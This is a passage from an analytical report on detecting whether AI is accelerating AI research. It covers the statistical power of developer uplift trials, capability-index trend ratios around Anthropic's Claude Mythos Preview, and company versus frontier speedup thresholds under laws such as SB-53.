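Luck can make one group of tasks easier than the other. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial finds a clear difference when there really is one of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The *minimum detectable speedup* is the smallest true speedup that a trial would find that often. For a true speedup of k, the number of tasks needed in each arm (with AI and without) is

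n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln k)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log times within an arm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one.

A trial can reduce σ by adjusting for how long each task was likely to take, which is why METR collected forecasts. The interval that Becker and colleagues published implies a σ of about 0.62 after that adjustment, and the last column uses this value.

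| True task speedup | Tasks per arm if σ = 1 | Tasks per arm if σ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 470 | 180 |
| 1.5x | 96 | 37 |
| 2x | 33 | 13 |
| 3x | 13 | 5 |
| 10x | 3 | 2 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because a trial with so few tasks also has to estimate σ from them. With σ = 1, detecting a 10x speedup takes about five tasks per arm.

Large speedups are therefore easy to distinguish from no speedup, but not from each other. Telling 2x from 3x again takes 96 tasks per arm, because 3x is 1.5 times 2x. If a rule takes effect at 2x and the true speedup is 2.2x, showing that the laboratory has exceeded 2x takes more than 1,700 tasks per arm.

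*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes limiting false alarms for new causal claims to 0.5% instead of 5%. That would raise every number in the table by about 70%, for example from 96 tasks to 162. The stricter limit makes sense for a trial that could halt a laboratory's research. It makes less sense for one that would only prompt an audit, because missing a real speedup may then be worse than a false alarm.

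The formula also treats every task as independent evidence, although one developer usually does several. If a trial assigns whole developers to work with or without AI, it needs more tasks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per developer and ρ is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between developers. With ten tasks each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so detecting a 1.5x speedup takes about 270 tasks per arm, or 27 developers.

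Flipping a coin for each task mostly avoids this, because fast and slow developers appear in both arms. But AI may help some developers more than others, and only recruiting more developers reduces the uncertainty this causes. Suppose about two-thirds of developers have speedups within a factor of 1.5 of the typical speedup. A trial with 16 developers then cannot reliably detect an average speedup below about 1.3x, however many tasks they do. With five developers, the limit is about 1.65x.

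*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. That is reasonable advice for early research in biology, but a speedup threshold is a go/no-go rule, and anyone who enforces one has to know how often the measurement will be wrong.

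### METR's two trials of programmers

In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers to 0.84x their normal speed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72x to 0.98x. Developers spent less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial tested early-2025 AI tools on large, mature projects that the developers knew very well, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

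Developers in METR's experiment overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Before starting, they expected it to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would be a 1.25x speedup. That estimate was about 1.5 times the speedup METR measured, an error as large as the lowest candidate threshold. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

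The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. People may therefore be better at judging where AI helps than how much it helps, which is a reason to use surveys to choose which tasks to test.

The second trial was larger, and by February 2026 METR had data on more than 800 tasks. Readers can calculate the minimum detectable speedup from the width of each published interval, which reflects how precise the estimate was.

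| METR trial | Task speedup (95% interval) | Minimum detectable speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 16 developers | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) | 1.25x |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) | 1.5x |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) | 1.2x |

The first trial was large enough to easily detect a 1.5x speedup, but it had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found. The result for returning developers is compatible with both no speedup and a 1.5x speedup.

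The estimate for the new developers is the most precise but the least believable. Taken literally, it rules out a speedup of 1.2x. METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher, because many of the people and tasks that would have shown it were missing. Some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, a 10x speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have stayed away because of the lower pay instead.

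Even after the coin flip, developers left some tasks unfinished. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, by contrast, developers left about as many tasks unfinished with AI as without it, and METR found little sign that the unfinished tasks affected the result.

### Newer trials, including research tasks

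*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a trial on AI research, a test of how quickly people can reproduce a published result from a paper's code and data. Five coauthors attempted results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each did five papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and five without AI, in random order, for 50 sessions in all. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it.

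Because the trial included only five people, its margin of error is wider than the standard error of 0.09 might suggest. The 95% interval is roughly 1.6x to 2.7x, and the trial could reliably have detected a speedup of about 1.4x. The true speedup may be higher than 2.11x, because Nadgir and colleagues capped sessions at three hours. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached that limit, and none of the sessions with AI did.

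This is good evidence that AI speeds up one part of AI research, but several features of the trial limit what it shows about the rest. The participants knew which condition they were in and had helped to design the study. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been better organised than usual. All the experiments had to run in under 45 minutes, which excludes most work that a chip shortage delays. Someone who reproduces a result already knows what the answer should be, whereas most new research ideas fail.

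Other recent evidence is more limited. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a small industry trial in which developers with an AI agent were no faster on any task on the first of two days. They finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit. On one task with a 30-minute limit, the two developers without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes, while the two with the agent ran out of time. There were too few attempts to estimate the average speedup reliably, but the results suggest that the 2x speedup for reproducing papers does not apply to every kind of technical work.

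Open-ended research is harder still to test. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve applied AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI's help. They found AI useful for reviewing literature and carrying out a specified plan, but struggled to check and combine its output before the deadline. The paper describes the session as a pilot, and it had no comparison group. Even with one, three teams would have been too few to detect anything but a very large speedup.

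Cost is one reason nobody has run a proper trial of whole research projects. A trial with 192 tasks is enough to detect a 1.5x speedup if σ = 1. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, that trial would cost about $58,000 with two-hour tasks and about $4.6 million with month-long projects. The AI under test would probably be out of date before the longer trial ended.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

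Sampling error is the easiest problem to solve, because adding more tasks reduces it. The follow-up trial's other problems would have remained even with 80,000 tasks instead of 800. For example, suppose AI speeds up half of a developer's tasks by 1.2x and the other half by 5x, and the developer submits only the first half. The geometric mean speedup across all the tasks is about 2.4x, but as the number of submitted tasks grows, the trial's estimate will converge on 1.2x.

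Very large experiments can also measure the wrong thing. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, who completed 26% more tasks with AI. Sampling error is a minor concern with that many people, but Becker and colleagues point out that the number of completed tasks can rise merely because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before random assignment, although some developers in the follow-up still produced work of different quality with and without AI.

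Changes in skill can bias a trial in either direction. People may be slow when they first use a tool, which might explain the robotics result. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with their AI editor, but could say little about what happens after that. Developers who rely on AI for a long time may also get worse at working without it, which would raise the measured speedup even if AI had not become more useful.

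AI agents have made it hard to measure how much time a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions and checking its work, and does something else during the 50 minutes the agent is working. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the speedup is 1x in elapsed time and 6x in the developer's working time. METR found its time records unreliable for developers who worked this way. The same problem affects the reproduction trial, because the agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions with AI. The trial measured a speedup of 2.11x, but a researcher who ran two such sessions at once could have reproduced papers about four times as fast as by hand.

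As a partial remedy, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone on the same tasks. It notes that adding the AI-only runs takes little extra work once researchers have timed the people. If AI alone does nearly as well as people with AI, a speedup per person no longer means much, and the number of agents a laboratory can afford to run becomes the better measure.

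Some laboratories may soon have no tasks left on which to compare working with and without AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, states that 713 of 739 recorded research and development tasks involved AI. The other 26 are fewer than the 33 per arm needed to detect even a 2x speedup with σ = 1, and people probably did them without AI because AI was unsuited to them. Participants could also rate a task as impossible without AI, which leaves no completion time to compare against. How people used AI also changed quickly. Over four weeks, the median participant's agents went from 11 to 28.5 actions per human instruction. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed throughout a trial, but that does not stop people from changing how they use it.

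Even a perfect estimate of task speedups would not be enough to tell whether a laboratory had crossed a threshold for algorithmic or aggregate progress, because chips and the choice of experiments also limit both kinds of progress.

### Withholding the newest model

METR has considered several changes to its design, and each solves one problem at the expense of another:

- Researchers could choose the tasks, so that developers cannot hold any back, but the tasks might then be less typical of real work.
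- Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but would leave less time to observe long projects.
- Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need many more of them.

An AI laboratory could compare successive models across whole teams rather than on single tasks. It could give its newest model to a random half of its research teams for three months while the others keep using the previous model. The laboratory can block the second group's access to the new model, so it does not have to rely on people's honesty. Measuring each team's results over the full three months would also include the effects of parallel agents and of AI on which tasks teams choose.

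However, the gain from one model to the next may be small. If the new model makes teams 1.25 times as productive and the standard deviation of the teams' log output is 0.5, the trial would need 79 teams per arm, more than many laboratories could provide. If comparing each team with its own earlier output halved that standard deviation, 20 teams per arm would be enough.

In a trial that gave half the teams the new model, the other teams would do 20% less research than they could have done, so the laboratory as a whole would lose 10%, or about nine days' work in the quarter. If the new model doubled productivity, the loss would be 25%, or more than three weeks. A company in a close race might refuse to accept such a loss, and the loss is largest when the speedup is most worrying. Any laboratory that already introduces new models gradually could run a trial with less lost work by drawing lots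 to decide which teams get access first.

The trial would also have to keep the teams from affecting each other, which *Principles and Guidelines* calls interference. Suppose two teams share 100 chips and their results are proportional to the chips they use. If the team with the new model has more experiments ready and takes 65 chips, the trial will show a 1.9x speedup even though the laboratory's total output has not changed. Giving each team a fixed share of the chips would prevent this. Shared code is harder to deal with, because an improvement by one team soon helps the others and makes the new model look less useful than it is.

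Finally, the trial compares two AI models, while most thresholds compare today's pace of research with the pace before AI helped much. A laboratory could repeat the trial with every new model and multiply the results. Three gains of 1.25x would multiply to 1.95x, but the errors would also accumulate. With 20 teams per arm and the smaller spread, the 95% interval for the product would run from about 1.5x to 2.6x. The product would also exclude any speedup AI had provided before the first trial, so a laboratory that started today could measure how fast its speedup was growing but would need another way to estimate the total.

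## Reading a speedup from capability trends

Capability trends can show the overall speedup in AI progress, which a series of trials would miss. An analyst scores successive models, fits a line through the older models' scores and checks whether the newest models' scores have risen faster than that line. Nobody has to work without AI, and the comparison includes years when AI helped little with research. However, the result is a multiple of aggregate progress, which more chips and staff also raise, so the analyst still has to find out what caused any change.

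### From benchmark scores to a ratio

A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, so the method combines many. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the AECI, uses item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. It places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best fit the observed results. A model that took only some of the tests still gets a score, but a less certain one. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models appear in both sets of results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

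In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues wrote the comparison as a formula:

r_n = (C_n − C_(n−1)) / (t_n − t_(n−1))

A company's frontier model is one that scores higher than all its earlier models. The company crosses the proposed common threshold when its score rises at least five times as fast as the baseline between two frontier models released at least three months apart. With a baseline of 16 points a year, the company would have to gain 20 points in three months. If it releases frontier models more often than every three months, the analyst compares the newest with the latest one released at least three months before it.

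Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date training ended than the release date, but companies do not always publish when training ended. They also warn that scores depend on the software around a model and on how much computing power the model may use to answer. If newer models make better use of both, a test with tight limits will understate recent progress.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

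Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic released on 7 April 2026, scored about 161. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 152 on 5 February, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on 24 November 2025. Anterola and colleagues used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the baseline, which was 16 points in 357 days. Anthropic instead fitted two joined lines to all its frontier models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the join at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the table shows two of those fits. All the ratios refer to Anthropic's aggregate progress.

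| Calculation | Baseline (points a year) | Newest pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues, since Opus 4.5 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66x |
| Anterola and colleagues, since Opus 4.6 | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29x |
| Anthropic, lines joined at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Anthropic, lines joined at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3x |

None of these ratios reaches 5x, but three of the four exceed Anthropic's 2x. The baselines are nearly the same, so the disagreement comes from the estimates of the most recent pace. Those estimates depend on how much recent history each calculation includes and how it draws the line. Anterola and colleagues connect two scores directly, while Anthropic fits lines that need not pass through the score of the model where they join. When the lines join at Opus 4.6, a single new model determines the later slope.

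Errors in the scores also make the ratio uncertain. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 16-point gain since Opus 4.5 could be from about 10 to 22 points, and the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.7x to 3.6x. For the 9-point gain since Opus 4.6, the interval for the ratio is 1.3x to 5.3x. The true error for Mythos Preview may be larger, because most benchmarks are too easy to give a precise score for such a strong model.

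Release dates can distort a short window just as badly. If Mythos Preview had been ready a month before its release, but the earlier models had not been ready a month before theirs, the ratio since Opus 4.5 would rise from 2.66x to 3.4x. The ratio since Opus 4.6 would double to 6.5x and exceed the 5x line. This sensitivity to dates is a good reason for the three-month minimum.

The two groups also disagree about how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that it has fairly little effect on the slope. Anthropic considers it the greatest source of uncertainty in its own analysis, and found that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method. Both can be right, because a slope through many models averages out the quirks of individual tests, while the newest model's position depends on which hard tests are included.

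### Whether AI caused the jump

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace, and gave four reasons. It called the reasons independent, but only the first is about what caused the speedup.

That reason is that people made the advances behind it. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved, who said they had received no significant help from the weaker models then available. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. Interviews are a reasonable way to trace a particular discovery, but they can miss help that is spread across many people. If AI let hundreds of engineers finish routine experiments sooner, the laboratory would move faster even though no single advance owed much to AI.

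The staff surveys support Anthropic's conclusion better than the interviews. The median reported gain in researcher productivity was 2x for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's estimates imply that a 2x gain makes aggregate progress about 1.1x as fast. Redwood Research's figures, which give labour much more weight, imply about 1.3x. Even the lowest ratio for Mythos Preview is 1.86x, so AI assistance probably explains only a minor part of the jump.

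Anthropic's second reason is that the slope measures past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from its predecessors, so the jump doesn't show what Mythos Preview itself can contribute. This is true, but it isn't evidence against AI having caused the jump. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company observes as well as one it expects, regardless of which model caused it.

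The other two reasons concern what Mythos Preview did once staff could use it. The 4x productivity gain they reported converts to less than 2x aggregate progress, and the first claims that the model had made major discoveries proved overstated on inspection. The conversion is the stronger reason, because even Redwood's more generous version gives only 1.75x. But neither reason helps explain why the slope of the capability trend had already changed.

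Later models offer a better test. If AI had caused the bend and its help kept growing, scores should have continued along the steeper line. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was on trend. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in late July, and Mythos 5 had scored 161.3, according to Anthropic. The company's best published score had therefore risen by about 1 point in three and a half months. The old trend would have added more than 4 points in that time, and a 2x pace would have added about 9. The ratio falls to about 1.6x when measured from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

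This looks more like one large step than a lasting change of pace, though the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models, so scores from April and July do not match exactly. The Opus models also belong to a different product line from the Mythos models, and a lab may have stronger unreleased models.

To help identify the cause, Anterola and colleagues also suggest checking whether scores on tests of AI research ability have risen faster too, and whether the company suddenly used more compute. An outside partner gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of its five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find those four. However, the problem had unusually clear and quick feedback. The result suggests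 that Mythos Preview would help build its successors more than Opus 4.6 had, but it does not show what produced Mythos Preview itself. Outsiders cannot check for a sudden rise in compute because they have no reliable figure for how much went into the model.

### How long a speedup takes to show

Suppose a laboratory normally gains b points a year and each model's score has a standard error of s points. If its aggregate progress rises to k times the baseline, a model released T years later will be (k − 1) × b × T points higher than it would have been at the old pace. The difference between two scores has an error of √2 × s. To limit false alarms to 5% and find a real speedup 80% of the time, as in the trials of programmers, the extra gain has to be 2.8 times that error, which gives

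T = 2.8 × √2 × s / ((k − 1) × b)

With b = 15 and s = 2, the extra gain must reach 7.9 points. The last column shows how the wait changes if the baseline slope has a standard error of 2 points a year.

| Aggregate speedup | Time to detect it, baseline known exactly | Time to detect it, baseline uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 13 months | 19 months |
| 2x | 6 months | 7 months |
| 3x | 3 months | 3 months |
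| 10x | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

A faster laboratory reaches the 7.9-point excess needed for detection sooner, but that excess equals about half a year of baseline progress whether the speedup is 1.5x or 10x. Raising the multiple in a rule therefore shortens the wait for a clear signal but doesn't reduce how far ahead of schedule capabilities are when it arrives. Only more precise scores can reduce that lead. The excess at detection would be about a quarter of a year with an error of 1 point per model, and a full year with an error of 4 points.

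An uncertain baseline mainly makes small speedups harder to detect. Over a year and a half, an error of 2 points a year in the baseline adds up to 3 points, which is a large part of what a 1.5x speedup produces in that time. Over three months, the same error adds up to only half a point.

The assumed error of 2 points is close to the standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.1 implied by Anthropic's 95% intervals for Opus 5 (158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic obtains these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals therefore reflect how much the score depends on which benchmarks are included, but not whether the whole collection favours tasks that are easy to check. When an analyst subtracts one model's score from another's, some of the error cancels if the two models took many of the same benchmarks.

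Detecting a high multiple quickly also requires new models to compare. Anthropic's last three frontier models before May 2026 came out 73 and 61 days apart. At 10x, a laboratory that waited 61 days for its next model would make 1.5 extra years of progress before anyone could measure the speedup, three times the excess that the formula gives. The laboratory could shorten the wait by scoring internal models and unfinished versions of the next one.

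The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on both the multiple and the window. At the old pace, a laboratory gains 3.75 points in three months. A 5x threshold over that window is 15 points above the expected gain, and random error is practically never that large. A 2x threshold is only 3.75 points above it, so random error alone would push a laboratory over the threshold in about one comparison out of eleven. Over a year, the 2x threshold is also 15 points above the expected gain, which nearly eliminates these false alarms. The longer window also keeps some single jumps from triggering the warning. An advance worth 8 points would push a laboratory over the 2x threshold in a three-month window, but over a year it would bring the total gain to only 23 points, or about 1.5x.

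### Measuring algorithmic efficiency directly

An analyst can measure algorithmic progress alone by fixing a level of performance and comparing the computing power that models from different years needed to reach it. Davidson's 2x pause line and 3x danger line refer to algorithmic progress alone.

Outsiders have to work from published models, which differ in size, data and purpose, and often have to estimate the computing power used, so their error bars are wide. Epoch AI's 95% interval for the halving time in pre-training, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8x to 6.3x a year. An analyst comparing two independent estimates of that precision, one for a baseline period and one for a recent period, could reliably detect a speedup in algorithmic progress only if it were about 3.2x or more. A single recent year would supply fewer models than the baseline, so its interval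 would probably be even wider. A laboratory could be well past Davidson's pause line before this method detected the speedup.

Estimates also differ in what they cover. For a normal year, they range from 3x for pre-training to 10x for the whole development process. A company that doubled its pace in pre-training, from 3x to 9x a year, would still be within that range. A company could therefore make an exceptional year look ordinary, or the reverse, by changing which stages of training it counted.

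A laboratory can estimate the gain from its own methods much more accurately by keeping last year's training recipe, training small models with the old and new recipes to the same score, and comparing the computing power each needed. Even with a 20% error in each figure, it could easily tell a 3x gain from a 9x one. The main weakness is that some improvements help more at larger scales, so small models may understate the gain. The comparison also omits gains from stages after pre-training unless the laboratory repeats those stages too.

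### Anthropic's successive findings on its 2x line

Anthropic's published conclusion stayed the same from April to September 2026, while the evidence behind it became harder for outsiders to check.

| Month | Model or report | Evidence from the trend | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Slope 1.86x to 4.3x the earlier one | AI has not doubled the pace |
| July | Opus 5 | Level with Mythos 5 | No sustained doubling caused by AI |
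| August | Risk Report, including Model 2 | Model 2 about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 | AI speeds up progress by less than 2x |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | In line with current trends | Risk from automated AI research still low |

Anthropic was already less confident in its conclusion in April than it had been for any earlier model. Its main evidence was that staff used Mythos Preview every day and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. The company admitted that such experience is hard to convey to others. But the April card did measure the pace of progress, whereas February's risk report, as METR pointed out, had considered only full automation.

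By July, Anthropic could no longer rely on its earlier tests to rule out dangerous research ability, because Opus 5 beat the highest human benchmarks on all but two of them. It turned to the AECI and to internal measures of productivity, AI use and output, though for competitive reasons it publishes only part of the internal measures. These measures showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering and less in research judgment, but not a "sustained" doubling. The word "sustained" adds a condition that isn't in Anthropic's policy, which sets no minimum duration.

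The August Risk Report covers Model 2, an unreleased internal Anthropic model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic says it is less confident because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Without such tests, a gain in research ability has to appear in daily use or in the index, and the index may be slow to reflect it. According to thezvi, Model 2's lead of 1.5 AECI points amounts to about a month of progress. Model 2 solved 62.8% of CoBench, a set of past technical problems at Anthropic that models have to diagnose, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Thezvi suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it many general skills.

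The August report also describes the doubling as a potential early warning. Anthropic is concerned about effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. In the company's example, effective compute grows 9x in a normal year, so these figures correspond to aggregate progress at roughly 3x to 10x the normal pace. A 2x threshold leaves some room before progress reaches 3x, but part of that room is lost because a 2x pace takes about six months to show clearly in the scores.

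Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, finds that the new model accelerates the company's research "in line with current trends". METR, which ran outside tests, agreed with the overall assessment. This finding offers limited reassurance, because acceleration can reach the company's 2x threshold while staying on trend. Estimates of aggregate progress that autumn ranged from Anthropic's 1.5x to METR's 1.9x, only a little below the threshold. The index has errors of 2 points per model, so it cannot be used to determine whether the company is now above or below 2x.

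## One developer or the whole frontier

Estimates such as 1.5x and 1.9x describe Anthropic alone, but governments also have to prepare for the most capable model from any developer. A *company threshold* compares each developer's newest models with its own earlier ones. A *frontier threshold* tracks the best model in the world at any time. The two can give very different multiples for the same few months. The multiples below refer to aggregate progress unless otherwise stated.

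### Whose progress the existing texts count

Anthropic's March 2025 policy used a frontier threshold. Its upper level would have been reached if the effective training compute of "the world's most capable model" grew roughly 1,000x in one year, as much as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35x a year, the product of 4.2x from more computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after training.

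Under that wording, Anthropic could have crossed its threshold because of a rival's model, and it could have doubled its own pace while in second place without crossing it. The same policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangering the world. A reckless rival could therefore have triggered Anthropic's threshold and also given Anthropic grounds to weaken the safeguards that threshold required.

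Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose, although the company has applied the test to its own models. OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3, is also about its own models. Google DeepMind's phrase "AI progress" could mean one developer's progress or that of the whole frontier.

Anterola and colleagues measure each company separately because they want to detect progress that a company's own AI caused. They also mention an alternative that compares the company's newest gain with an industry-wide baseline, taken from the models that set records across the whole field. This would help with young companies, which have no trend for 2018 to 2024, and with companies that used to progress slowly. A developer that once gained 10 points a year and now gains 30 has a 3x speedup against its own past, but only 2x against a frontier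 pace of 15.

### The catch-up problem

A developer six months behind the frontier that draws level in three months has made nine months of progress in three. That is a 3x speedup, and it requires no automated research. The developer already knows that the leader's results are possible, and it may be able to copy published methods, hire people who have used them or train on the output of better models. If a developer is L months behind and draws level in T months, while the frontier moves at its normal pace,

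catch-up multiple = 1 + L/T

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The table shows the speedup a company would appear to have if it closed such a gap.

| Starting gap | Closed in 3 months | Closed in 6 months | Closed in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 2.2x | 1.6x |
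| 14 months | 5.7x | 3.3x | 2.2x |

A developer that catches up with the frontier can gain only as much extra progress as it was behind. The common floor of 5x for three months amounts to one extra year of progress, so a developer less than a year behind could not reach it just by catching up. But a developer could cross a 2x threshold with no minimum duration just by closing a four-month gap in three months.

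The speedup a developer would need to catch up depends on whether the analyst measures the gap in months or in points. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months of progress. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps, and just after a jump every other developer is many points behind but only a few weeks behind. Closing the gap in three months would be a 2.3x speedup if measured in months and 3.1x if measured in points.

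With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose by 16 points in 134 days, 2.66 times its earlier pace. The frontier normally gains about 15 points a year, or 5.5 in 134 days. Catching up could explain the other 10.5 points only if Anthropic had been more than eight months behind the frontier when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Anthropic was probably much less than eight months behind the frontier. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 in February 2024, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. Over the next 21 months, Anthropic's public models gained about 13.4 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the frontier gained about 15. At those rates, Anthropic would have ended up about 3 points behind, or two to three months. Subtracting those 3 points lowers the speedup from 2.66x to about 2.2x, so catching up explains less than a third of the unusual gain.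 The estimate combines two versions of the index, and each score may be off by a couple of points, but an eight-month gap still looks unlikely.

The same subtraction could be a general rule, counting only the points a developer gains above the best score anyone had at the start of the period. The developer that makes nine months of progress in three would then get credit for three months, a speedup of 1x. But the rule could miss a developer that is catching up because AI has taken over its research. If the fast pace continues after the developer has drawn level, copying can no longer explain it, but by then the developer has the most capable model in the world.

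### Speedups that the frontier hides

A frontier threshold has the opposite weakness, because it misses a speedup at a trailing developer until that developer takes the lead. If the developer starts L months behind and speeds up to k times the normal pace, this takes L/(k − 1) months. With a seven-month gap, the delay is 14 months at 1.5x, three and a half months at 3x and about three weeks at 10x. Epoch AI notes that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, so a frontier threshold could not have detected any speedup at a Chinese company in that period.

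A leading company can also speed up its research without releasing its best models. Anthropic told Axios that its internal Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. If that data helps to train a public model, outsiders may see part of the gain months later without knowing where it came from.

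Model 2 shows that a hidden lead is possible, but this one looked small, at 1.5 points on Anthropic's index. Anthropic also says the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi says a developer might legitimately hold such a model back because it is too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors speed up.

Anthropic's own rules require it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Its regular risk reports must also cover such models, including at least any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and in that time a laboratory makes three months of normal progress at a 3x speedup, or ten months at 10x.

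The frontier is hard to interpret even when companies release everything, because the leading model changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and o1 had the next-longest lead, at just over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. A single year's gain at the frontier may therefore combine improvements that came from several companies and had different causes, and no company is clearly responsible for the total.

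More competition can even make progress appear to speed up slightly when it hasn't. Suppose four companies have equally good models and each score has an error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 2 points too high on average, because the top scorer is usually one whose error was in its favor. If three rivals caught up with a single leader within a year, the frontier would appear to advance 17 points that year instead of 15, a false speedup of about 1.1x.

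Turnover also weakens promises that depend on being ahead, such as Anthropic's commitment to delay development when it clearly leads. Because the top model usually changes within two months, clear evidence of a lasting lead will be rare, though a benchmark lead isn't the same as a lead in automated research.

### Which developers the law would reach

A threshold for individual companies must specify which companies it covers. It could use the tests that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, already use to sort developers by size. Neither law contains a speedup multiple. Both require developers to address catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage.

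SB-53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amended law uses nearly the same criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are far above the revenue threshold. California also requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, but not about how fast they improve.

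These tests fit a speedup threshold poorly. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties, and a company whose revenue has just passed the limit avoids them until the following year. The compute test also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If training efficiency normally triples every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 in a year. At three times that pace, the same drop would take four months. A developer could then match today's frontier without coming under the law.

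Anthropic recommends that governments spare smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must submit a safety analysis. That is sensible for most rules, but a speed rule should at least cover any developer whose models come within a few months of the frontier, whatever its revenue. This capability test would also cover developers that are catching up, before they take the lead. State officials would still have little practical power to audit a laboratory in China.

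### Whose AI caused the speedup

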